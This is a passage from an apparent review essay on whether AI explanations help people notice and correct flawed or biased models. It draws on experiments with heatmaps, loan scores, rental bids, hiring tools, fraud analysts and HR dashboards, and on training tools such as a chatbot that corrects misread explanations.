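A reader can recognise the word "sex" on a chart, but an image model's inputs are pixels, and the cue that drives its output may be a tag in a corner or a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues planted such cues in training images to test whether explanations help people detect a cue they have not heard of. They tested heatmaps, concept activation and training-point ranking. Concept activation scores how much a concept chosen by a person, such as stripes, influences the model's prediction of a category. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected an output.

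Concept activation can test for a hospital tag only if somebody thinks to test for it, and a heatmap can highlight the tag only if the reader opens an X-ray that has one. Blur was hard to find even for researchers who knew it was there, perhaps because a highlighted background looks much the same whether the model uses the blur or the scenery.

A highlighted tag is also weak evidence that a model relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely heatmaps matched an ideal heatmap marking only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For a dog-breed classifier and a planted tag, the simplest heatmap method scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so seeing the tag highlighted would hardly help someone tell which model they had.

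The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible irrelevant cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
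|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model, and that only concept activation led warned participants to reject it. Judging by the median ratings, explanations helped slightly more than this suggests. Unwarned people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model lower than the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated both at 4. But the faulty model's median rating with those explanations was 3, the middle of the scale, and people who give a model that rating might well still approve it.

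*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this work and proposes a way to score explanation methods. Its outlook is more optimistic: according to its subtitle, some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. A good score would mean that the explanations contain a usable trace of the cue, but researchers would still have to test whether readers notice it.

People may also notice a cue without treating it as a fault. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The explanation for each verdict was five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar to the first, meaning it had used the details that stayed the same in all five and ignored those that varied. An instruction video warned participants that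 if the pictures were too similar, the AI might not recognise danger in other situations.

Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. They preferred it to keep the details that matter:

| Detail | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
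| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background was irrelevant, so people who recognised the fault should have rated the AI lower when the backgrounds matched. On average, participants were indifferent, and this was not because opposite opinions cancelled out. The background changed the average rating by less than five points for 40 of the 59 participants, while 14 preferred matching backgrounds and only five preferred varied ones. When the pictures were inconsistent about distance, participants rated the AI higher if the backgrounds matched.

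Müller found a similar preference for close matches in an earlier railway experiment, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025). Participants rated the AI just as low when it grouped people doing different things on the tracks as when it consistently showed the wrong activity. They seem to have judged the explanation by how closely it resembled the original picture.

Müller and Klausing note that concept-based explanations have helped people find biases in other studies, where the explanation typically isolated a single feature such as a watermark. In the railway task, people had to notice what was repeated across five busy scenes and then decide it was undesirable. Nobody asked them whether the AI had used the background, so the ratings cannot show which step failed.

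### Whether the order of examples matters

The order of examples could also sway people who look for a pattern across them. A reviewer who reads ten sound explanations in a row may stop looking for flaws before she reaches a bad one. Earlier evidence on this was mixed. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much later, and a 2020 experiment in which order had no effect on trust.

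Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments with a total of 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box around the area that a fictitious face detector had supposedly used. They had six seconds to accept the box or drag it onto the face. The first experiment used 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third.

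The order made very little difference. Participants' final boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face in all three groups, and the groups rated the model almost identically. The clearest effect was on difficult photographs where the model had misplaced its box. Among people who had seen most of the errors early, final boxes overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. In the second experiment, participants believed that the developers had updated the model between two sessions, and its accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how much they agreed with it in the second.

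This is reassuring for people who correct explanations and know what a good one looks like. For example, they know that a face detector should look at the face. Someone searching for an unknown cue has no such standard, and the first few examples they see might shape their idea of what is normal. The experiments did not test this.

### Noticing a feature and accepting it

The comments Goyal and colleagues collected show that people can notice the same feature and react to it differently. Many participants wrote that gender should not decide a loan. But one agreed with a favourable prediction for a man because, according to the AI, men were more likely to repay. Another wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". Both had noticed the bias and accepted it, much like the one-third of participants in Dodge and colleagues' experiment who considered race a fair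 or neutral input.

This view had some basis in the data, because the researchers had made women less likely to repay. A person who believes that lenders may use anything that predicts repayment would see no fault in the model, regardless of the law. Proxies leave more room for disagreement. Two people who both reject the use of age could still disagree about whether a lender may consider old accounts, especially if the lender had evidence that people with old accounts repaid less often.

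People's own prospects may also affect what they call bias. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study perceived much less bias (0.98 standard deviations) when they expected the model to give them a loan or thought it would be right to refuse them. But perceiving less bias could also have made them more likely to agree with the model's decisions. All 19 non-binary participants judged the model they saw to be discriminatory, including those who saw the fair version. The researchers had made that version fair by limiting the difference in approval rates between groups, but it still used sex and age as inputs. Someone who thinks a lender should never collect those facts would be right to object, but a researcher who counts only unequal approval rates would record the objection as a false alarm.

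Disputes about irrelevant cues are often about facts, and Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a cue is spurious takes domain expertise. Müller and Klausing's railway pictures, for example, all came from a testing facility, where the background had no bearing on danger. But train drivers on a real line can infer a good deal from their surroundings, and a driver might reasonably want the AI to take the background into account.

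Experimenters can separate noticing from objecting by asking about each. Suppose 100 people see the original loan model. The researchers first ask what lowered applicants' scores, and 70 people mention age. They then ask for objections, and 40 people, all of them among the 70, object to the age penalty. The hit rate for noticing is 70%, and 30 people noticed the penalty but accepted it. A clearer explanation could help only the other 30, who never mentioned age. Persuading those who accepted the penalty would take an argument that lenders should not use age, which a list of weights does not provide.

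## Whether people who see a flaw override the system

Suppose the 40 people who objected to the age penalty now work for the lender and can reverse its decisions. They have already looked at the explanation, noticed the flaw and judged it serious. They still have to reverse the right decisions, and they can object to the model without knowing which ones those are.

The sound version of the loan score has no age penalty and the correct sign for missed payments. The flawed version reaches the same decision for 82.5% of applicants. A reviewer who knows only that the model penalises age might approve everyone over 60 whom it refused. Out of 1,000 applicants, she would reverse 225 refusals. The sound score would approve 100 of those people and refuse the other 125, who all have low incomes. She would be right about the flaw, but her overrides would reduce agreement with the sound score from 82.5%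 to 80%.

A reviewer with the full list of signed weights could do much better. She could reverse exactly the 175 decisions that the two faults changed, by approving the 100 older applicants with high incomes and clean records and refusing the 75 younger applicants with low incomes and a missed payment.

People can also avoid looking at the explanation in the first place. A loan officer whose bonus depends on repayment has a reason not to open an explanation if she suspects that the model relies on something she would object to, because knowing might force her to choose between her bonus and her principles. The experiments described below could not detect this avoidance, because the researchers put the explanation on the screen for everyone in the groups that received one.

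### When an override improves accuracy

In a yes-or-no task, reversing a wrong answer makes it right and reversing a right answer makes it wrong, so:

final accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases where the person reverses a wrong answer − share where the person reverses a right answer

If an AI errs in 20 of 100 cases and a person reverses 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, accuracy stays at 80%. She did better than guessing, since she reversed half of the wrong answers and only an eighth of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.15. Her overrides don't raise accuracy because the AI gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The table shows how someone with the same hit and false-alarm rates would do with better and worse systems.

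| AI's errors in 100 cases | Wrong answers reversed | Right answers reversed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | about 6 | 69%, up from 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 80%, unchanged |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | about 12 | 86%, down from 95% |

If overriding a correct AI is as bad as following a wrong one, a person should override only when she thinks the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. When the system is accurate, she needs strong evidence that it is wrong in the particular case. Many experiments use an AI that is wrong about half the time so that participants see enough errors, which makes overriding look more useful than it would be with a better system.

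### Overrides that follow perceived unfairness

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022; final version 2024) tested whether people who see a model using gender can tell which of its answers to reject. In the study, 600 people read 14 short online biographies and decided, with an AI's recommendation, whether each one described a professor or a teacher. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

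The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies. One used words relevant to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The two models gave identical recommendations for the 14 biographies. Six recommendations were wrong, and all six matched a gender stereotype. The models classified three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

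One group saw the first model's most predictive words highlighted, a second group saw the other model's, and a third saw only the recommendations. The highlights came from LIME and used one colour for words that pointed to "professor" and another for those that pointed to "teacher", so the explanations were local and directional.

Participants who saw gendered words rated the fairness of the AI's procedures 2.54 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.53 for those who saw task-relevant words. The group that saw gendered words also overrode the AI more often, but was no better at choosing when to do so. The percentages in the table appear to cover the 12 recommendations that matched a stereotype, half of which were wrong. The d′ values are approximate because they are based on group averages.

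| Words highlighted | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% | 59.5% | 0.5 |
| Task-relevant | 46% | 32% | 56.9% | 0.4 |
| Gendered | 51% | 36% | 58.0% | 0.4 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). People who saw gendered words reversed significantly more correct recommendations than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.012), but hardly any more incorrect ones.

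Schoeffer and colleagues propose that explanations affect overrides by changing how fair the AI seems. In their account, people override the AI more when its explanation shows gendered words, which make it look unfair, than when it shows task-relevant words. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. Among participants who saw gendered words, those who rated the AI less fair overrode more of both the correct and the incorrect recommendations, in about the same proportion.

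The experiment supports the first part of this account better than the second. Because the researchers assigned the highlights at random, the highlighted words must have caused the difference in fairness ratings. But participants gave those ratings after finishing the task, so some may have called the AI unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

The explanations also changed who suffered from the mistakes. The researchers measured the gap between men and women in each type of error:

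| Participants' error | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a man who teaches a professor | 58.9% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| Called a woman who teaches a professor | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| Gap | 19.0 points | 19.9 points | 16.2 points |
| Called a male professor a teacher | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Called a female professor a teacher | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
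| Gap | 19.3 points | 24.1 points | 9.7 points |

Gendered words halved the gap between male and female professors, which made the decisions fairer by the usual standard of equal error rates. But about half of that improvement came from new mistakes about men, whose error rate rose by 5 points, while the rate for women fell by slightly less. Participants became more likely to reject stereotyped recommendations, both correct and incorrect.

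The gap for professors widened with task-relevant words, although the recommendations were the same. A model can make stereotyped errors without using pronouns, and people have less reason to suspect it when the listed words look sensible.

People understandably overrode the wrong cases. A highlighted "she" shows that the AI had a poor reason for recommending "teacher", but the woman may still be a teacher. The best response is to ignore the recommendation and judge the biography independently, which participants were not very good at. The loan score is easier to correct because a reviewer can see from its list of weights exactly how many points to add back.

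### Biased advice about rents

Explanations can also draw people towards biased advice, as they did in the loan study by Goyal and colleagues. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), Wang, Liang and Yin asked participants to act as travel agents bidding for one-night rentals in New York. A bid succeeded if it met the host's minimum price, which participants did not know. Participants kept half of whatever they saved from the client's budget, so they earned the most by bidding as low as possible without losing the rental.

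The analysis included 459 people. One group bid without an AI. The others saw price predictions from a model with either low or high racial bias, and half of them also saw explanations based on SHAP. These coloured each fact about the listing red if it raised the predicted price and blue if it lowered it. The explanations consistently showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount in the high-bias model, while race made very little difference in the low-bias model.

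The researchers divided each bid by the client's budget, then subtracted the average for White hosts from the average for Black hosts. A negative result means Black hosts received lower bids. The median was −0.082 with the high-bias model and −0.004 with the low-bias model, or about $16 and $1 on a budget of $200. People's bids were less biased than the model's predictions, so people partly resisted the bias.

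Explanations made the bids less fair. The median was −0.023 with explanations and −0.011 without them (p = 0.025). Each participant also bid on two very similar listings, one with a Black host and one with a White host. For these listings, the median was −0.036 with explanations and 0 without them (p = 0.032), a difference of about $7 on a $200 budget.

Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the AI influenced each bid:

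influence = (participant's bid − average bid without AI) / (AI's prediction − average bid without AI)

If people without an AI bid $150 on average and the AI predicts $100, a bid of $120 covers $30 of the $50 gap, so the AI's influence is 0.6. When the AI's prediction was lower than the average unaided bid, the high-bias model influenced bids to Black hosts more than bids to White hosts. Explanations seemed to increase this difference, but the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.061).

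The researchers suggest that explanations led people to justify the bias as a pattern the model had found in the data. Black hosts in the dataset charged less than White hosts even for similar listings, $134.60 a night on average compared with $161.80. The payment scheme therefore gave participants a reason to accept an explanation that linked a Black host to a lower price, because using it could earn them more. Nobody asked participants whether they had noticed the role of race, so some may have missed it and others may have used it knowingly.

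The comparison of bids with and without explanations also combines the two models. On the pair of similar listings, bids from people who used the high-bias model did not differ significantly with and without explanations. It is therefore unclear how much of the harm came from people who saw race lowering a price.

### Biased advice about job candidates

In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), participants chose between pairs of job candidates. They made 20 choices alone, 20 with an AI's recommendations and 20 more alone. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. The "AI" was a simple rule. For some participants, it recommended the man whenever a pair included a man and a woman, and for others it recommended the woman.

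Half of the participants also saw counterfactual explanations. A typical one stated that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if her education score had been higher. These explanations were unfaithful because the recommendation depended only on gender. Their content did not reveal the bias, so participants could find it only by noticing from the photographs that the AI always favoured the same gender.

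Only eight of the 294 people in the final sample mentioned any systematic bias when the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool. The question was optional, so more people may have noticed one, but about 65% gave a substantive answer. Some 51 people tried to work out the AI's method and guessed, for example, that it favoured education or the candidate on the left. Participants followed the recommendations about 70% of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference to this.

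Kuhl and Bush then tested whether the bias persisted after the AI was removed. They compared participants' choices before and after the AI phase, using only pairs with equal total scores. People who had seen recommendations without explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured. Those who had also seen explanations shifted the other way, and the difference between these patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

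The evidence for this unexpected reversal comes from 130 participants in four groups of 31 to 37. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations gave people some implicit awareness of the bias, which made them push back against it. But those people had followed the AI about as often as everyone else while it was advising them, and hardly anyone mentioned bias afterwards. The shift was also not clearly an improvement, since favouring women when two candidates have equal scores is no fairer than favouring men.

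After using the AI, participants in the rental experiment made ten bids on their own, and the groups no longer differed in how fairly they bid. Wang and colleagues point out that people had used the AI for only ten bids and had received no feedback, so they may not have had time to learn from it or reason to believe it. Participants in the hiring experiment made 20 choices with the AI, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether longer exposure makes bias persist.

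### More confidence, but no better decisions

Many people who oversee AI systems at work do this kind of reviewing every day, and they may be better at it than online volunteers. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews in total. For each case, participants saw the model's score, sometimes with a bar chart of Shapley values and a short list of reasons. They decided whether there was a risk and rated their confidence.

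The researchers compared eight versions of the Shapley calculation, which differ in how they fill in unrevealed features. None reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise, so any one version could still moderately help or harm accuracy.

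Three of the methods raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60% compared with no explanation. The paper's abstract calls the rise in confidence consistent, but that is too strong because the other two methods raised the odds by only 2% and 11%. Where confidence did rise, people's decisions were no better. An analyst who feels surer may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion or look up another record.

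Explanations added little to the time people spent on a typical case, between 0 and 16% depending on the method. Some participants may have only glanced at the bar chart. If so, they didn't read the explanation properly, and more faithful Shapley values would not fix that.

A second experiment from 2026, reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured how often advice changed people's minds. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong half the time.

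Following such an AI can improve accuracy in a yes-or-no task only by luck. On average, each participant gave up 1.0 right answers to follow wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers by following right advice, a net loss of about 0.4 right answers.

The study gives weaker evidence that the explanations themselves made decisions worse. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to a wrong answer was only 0.11, which chance could explain in a sample of 200. The paper's case instead depends on a statistical model of how people perceived the AI. Explanations made it seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were more likely to trust its competence and hold it responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes went with more switches to wrong answers:

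total association = direct association + association through trust and responsibility = −0.255 + 0.428 = +0.173

The negative direct figure means that people who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these switches than others with the same level of trust and responsibility. Perhaps they understood its advice better, but the positive links through trust and responsibility outweighed this negative one. Perceived transparency had an almost identical total association with useful switches (+0.174), so people who found the AI transparent changed their answers more often in both directions. Matschak and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey after the task and did not assign them at random, so some other difference between participants could explain the pattern.

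### Cases where explanations did help

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, reports mixed results. In some studies, people who saw explanations decided more accurately than people who saw only recommendations. A few found that people and AI together outperformed either one alone. In other studies, explanations made no difference or led people to rely on the AI at the wrong times.

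Some of the improvements may have come from people following the AI more often. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person overrides 20 at random, 18 of them right and two wrong. Her accuracy is 90 − 18 + 2 = 74%. If an explanation persuades her to override only 10 cases, again at random, her accuracy rises to 82%, even though she is no better at recognising mistakes. The same explanation would not improve her accuracy with an AI that was wrong half the time.

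Schoeffer and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception. To rule it out, researchers have to report separately how often people override correct and incorrect advice.

Following the system less can also look like success, because it can reduce overreliance. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21% compared with feature importance scores, but this may only mean that people followed the system less. The 21% also does not show how much counterfactual explanations help compared with no explanation.

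An explanation is more likely to help people choose which decisions to override if it gives them information they can check and did not already have. In the Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment, explanations helped slightly with the decision based on an incorrect entry, which people could compare with the facts about the applicant. In the biography task, even highlighting relevant words did not help, perhaps because participants could already read the whole text and the highlights added no new information about the person.

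### Why acceptance is weak evidence

An applicant cannot reverse a refusal herself, but she can appeal. If appeals fall, an organisation might take this as a sign that its explanations are working and its decisions are sound.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly, and 30% of both the rightly and the wrongly refused appeal. The lender then adds a reassuring explanation to its letters, and the appeal rate falls to 20% in both groups. Total appeals drop from 300 to 200, which makes the lender's records look better. But the original decisions are no more accurate, and only 40 of the wrongly refused applicants now appeal, down from 60.

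In the credit experiment, people who saw the fullest explanation challenged flawed decisions less often than people who saw only the data, even though the decisions were the same.

An applicant may accept a refusal because she finds the explanation convincing, doubts that an appeal would succeed, lacks the time to make one, or doesn't realise that the system uses her old bank account as a proxy for her age. To find out whether its refusals are sound, the lender would have to recheck a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed.

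## What readers must know, and what training and guidance add

Readers lack different kinds of knowledge, and help with one gap may not help with another. An applicant who doesn't know that the age of a bank account can indicate a person's age will miss the age bias, however carefully she reads her refusal letter. Another reader might know this but misread the minus sign that shows the direction of a factor's effect.

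### Four kinds of knowledge

People need at least four kinds of knowledge to find faults in a model from its explanation. The table shows how a reader of the invented loan score could make a mistake without each one.

| What the reader needs to know | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|
| How to read the display | Thinks the plus in "missed payment: +10" means more risk, when it means a higher score |
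| What the display leaves out | Sees missed payments in an unsigned ranking and assumes that they lower the score |
| The domain | Reads "+10" correctly but doesn't know that missed payments should count against an applicant |
| Which features are unacceptable | Reads "over 60: −16" correctly but believes that lenders may penalise age |

A retired bank manager who has never seen a Shapley plot needs different help from a statistician who has never worked in a bank.

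*Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025) sets out what teachers need to know about explainable AI to prepare their students. A working group of the European Digital Education Hub, an EU-funded online community, wrote the report. The group believes that the public doesn't know what to ask about AI systems and lacks the training to understand the explanations.

Bellas and colleagues include ethics in their competences for schools. It covers bias and discrimination, so it corresponds to knowing which features are unacceptable. For vocational education, they add the ability to interpret AI outputs within a trade. Medical assistants, for example, would learn to question a system that decides which patients are most urgent, which requires domain knowledge. Bellas and colleagues also want students to understand that people remain responsible for decisions made with AI, which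 could affect whether someone acts after noticing a fault.

The school competences present explainable AI as a way to learn about a model's limitations, but they cover less about the limitations of explanations themselves. A student could learn that models can be biased and still assume a direction of effect that an unsigned ranking doesn't show. The competences are also teaching proposals, not trial results, so they don't show that students who acquire them would find more faults.

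### HR managers and a ranking of job applicants

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, examined whether explanations work better for people who know more about AI. They showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, which they had recreated from a real vendor's advertising. In the original, the top candidate had an A grade despite a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and nothing on the screen explained why.

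All the managers first saw the dashboard without an explanation. The researchers then randomly assigned each manager to one of three versions, which added either a list of important features, counterfactuals under the heading "What if?", or the general criteria the model used to rank applicants. Managers judged five statements about each dashboard, such as whether the person in second place had more suitable skills. They could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so guessing would score about 1.7 out of 5.

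The managers also rated their own AI literacy on 15 items, such as whether they could explain in general terms how machine learning works. Kalff and Simbeck classed 91 of them as having low literacy, 185 medium and 134 high. The table shows the average number of correct answers without and then with each explanation. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
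|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Model criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Only one of the nine groups improved significantly, and its starting score was oddly low. The other two high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 with the same plain dashboard. If this group had started near their average, it would have gained about 1 point instead of 1.4. That would still be a large improvement, and the group's final score of 3.35 is the highest in the table.

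Kalff and Simbeck measured how helpful managers found the dashboard as part of a five-point index that also covered trust, transparency, comprehensibility and whether managers felt able to act on the information. All three explanations raised this index significantly among managers with medium or high literacy, by about 0.3 to 0.5 points. Managers with low literacy also gave slightly higher ratings, but chance could explain the increases. The model criteria had the most worrying effect, because managers with medium literacy rated that dashboard about half a point higher than the plain one but understood it less well.

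The study provides little evidence about global directional explanations. The list of important features did not show how strongly each one counted, and Kalff and Simbeck don't mention plus or minus signs. The counterfactuals implied a direction for the particular changes they described. The model criteria were global, but they described the model's decision rules in words and, judging by the paper's description, did not list signed effects. None of the managers had to find a fault. The study also had no group that saw the plain dashboard twice, so boredom or fatigue could have lowered some of the second scores.

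Self-rated AI literacy was a poor predictor of performance. On the plain dashboard, managers who rated their literacy as low outscored those who rated it as high in all three experimental groups. Kalff and Simbeck suggest that the managers with high self-ratings were overconfident. The plain dashboard left a lot unexplained, so people who thought they knew how AI works may have guessed at what was missing, while others were more willing to admit that they couldn't tell.

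### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

An earlier experiment directly tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people in the United Kingdom four explanations of models that predicted disease risk. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so any mistakes participants made came from misreading the explanations.

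After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement, and the table shows how often participants got it right. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% |
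| Feature importance | How much each feature matters to the whole model, without direction | 68% |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would alter one person's prediction | 53% |
| Whole model | A decision tree, or an equation with its coefficients | 50% |

Participants could not judge the second statement from the explanation, so the correct answer was always that it was impossible to infer. For feature importance, one such statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, but the bars showed only that these features mattered. With counterfactuals, only 39% of participants recognised that they couldn't tell, and significantly fewer did with the other three explanations.

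Most people who saw unsigned importance bars were therefore willing to say whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. In a sensible model they would often guess correctly, since a higher body mass index tends to go with diabetes. But the same guessing would lead them to miss the wrong sign in the loan score. Among people who saw importance bars, those who drew unsupported conclusions were also more confident than those who recognised that the bars lacked the information.

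Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are easier to misinterpret when they are easier to understand. They have strong evidence that people misinterpret explanations, but weaker evidence for this trade-off. The tree and the equation were hard to understand, yet people were not significantly better at recognising what those displays left out than what the two easiest displays left out. The pattern also depends largely on counterfactuals, and the researchers had to write different statements for each explanation, so some statements may have been trickier than others.

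Education helped people both understand what an explanation showed and recognize what it left out. A background in science or technology was associated with better answers about what was shown, but not with significantly better recognition of omissions. People who understood more of the displayed information were no better at spotting omissions either. A course that only taught people to read charts might therefore not help them notice what an explanation leaves out.

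### Correcting a misreading

Three of the same researchers later tried to teach that second kind of knowledge. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) describes a chatbot that corrects people when they draw unsupported conclusions. The researchers first interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. For one applicant, the interviewees saw a signed list of feature contributions, a counterfactual, and individual conditional expectation curves, which show how the applicant's score would change as each feature changes.

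Four of the nine misread the signed contributions, assuming that a negative contribution meant the applicant should increase the feature. In the corrected loan model, an applicant who has missed a payment sees "missed payment: −8", which this reading would take to mean that she should miss more payments. The sign describes the effect of her current value, not the effect of raising it. All nine also treated the steepness or shape of a feature's curve as a measure of how much that feature had contributed to the current score.

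More explanations did not reliably correct these ideas. When the interviewees saw all three displays together, some used one to confirm what they had wrongly concluded from another. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation often did not correct the original mistake, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong.

The Navigator checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer a user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and provides one that can. The researchers tested it on 316 people, each of whom saw either signed contributions or individual curves. One group saw the explanation with a short description, another could talk to a restricted chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. The researchers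 then took the chatbot away and tested everyone on two new applicants.

Each person answered ten questions. The explanation had enough information to answer four of them, and for the other six the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help during practice | Contributions: answerable questions | Contributions: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
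| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Answers to the answerable questions about curves were also 13.4 percentage points better with the Navigator than with the explanation alone. Across all ten questions, accuracy for the three groups was 49.3%, 61.5% and 76.0% with contributions, and 40.1%, 49.2% and 72.0% with curves. (Two of the totals for contributions don't match the separate scores, which imply about 44% for the explanation alone and 72% for the Navigator.)

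People who used the chatbot that kept pointing out limits did better on the answerable questions, so they had become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If the chatbot had only taught them to answer "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on the answerable questions.

Why the Navigator worked is less clear. People with a chatbot took about 16 minutes to complete the study, while the others took 10, so extra practice could explain some of their improvement. The main experiment had no group that used an ordinary chatbot for as long. The test also took place in the same session and used the same type of explanation. The model had no planted fault, so the experiment shows that people learned to read an explanation more carefully, not that they could find an objectionable feature.

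### Technical background and the enjoyment of thinking

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) found that people with technical training make their own mistakes when interpreting explanations, so an organisation may not prevent misinterpretation by giving them the job. The study compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 online participants who had no background in AI. Everyone watched videos of three robots making identical moves across a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. One robot gave reasons in plain sentences, one only announced its moves, and one displayed a list of unlabelled numbers.

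The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, with no information about why one move was better than another. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they ranked it as more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to diagnose failures, even when they didn't know what they meant. Some participants without an AI background also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

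These results are rankings of robots and don't measure whether people could find a fault, and students may differ from online workers in many other ways. But Kaur and colleagues found a similar problem among professional data scientists, some of whom defended explanations that made no sense. Technical training can help people read a display, but it can also make them too willing to believe it means something. The later results from Kalff and Simbeck are consistent with this, since the managers who claimed to know the most about AI did worst on the plain dashboard.

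Organisations could also select people by personality traits such as need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. In the experiments on explanation scope, this trait affected which type of explanation led people to copy wrong advice. But *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people who scored high and low on it. The study's 288 participants each decided on eight loan requests, with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and one of four types of explanation.

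Earlier studies also disagree about the effect of need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. Cau and Spano cite a 2021 nutrition experiment in which people high in this trait performed better when the system made them think before accepting advice. In a 2022 experiment, such people learned more from explanations that came without a recommendation. A 2023 experiment with mazes found no such difference. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less when a task is complex. The evidence is too inconsistent to justify choosing reviewers by their need for cognition or giving high scorers less training.

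### Turning explanations into questions

Designers can also try to make people think harder, whatever their personality. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* describes an experiment in which 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. One group received an AI's recommendation with an ordinary explanation, another received the explanation as a question to work through themselves, and a third received no feedback. People who got questions were significantly more accurate on logically flawed statements than either other group, and more of them wanted to check further sources.

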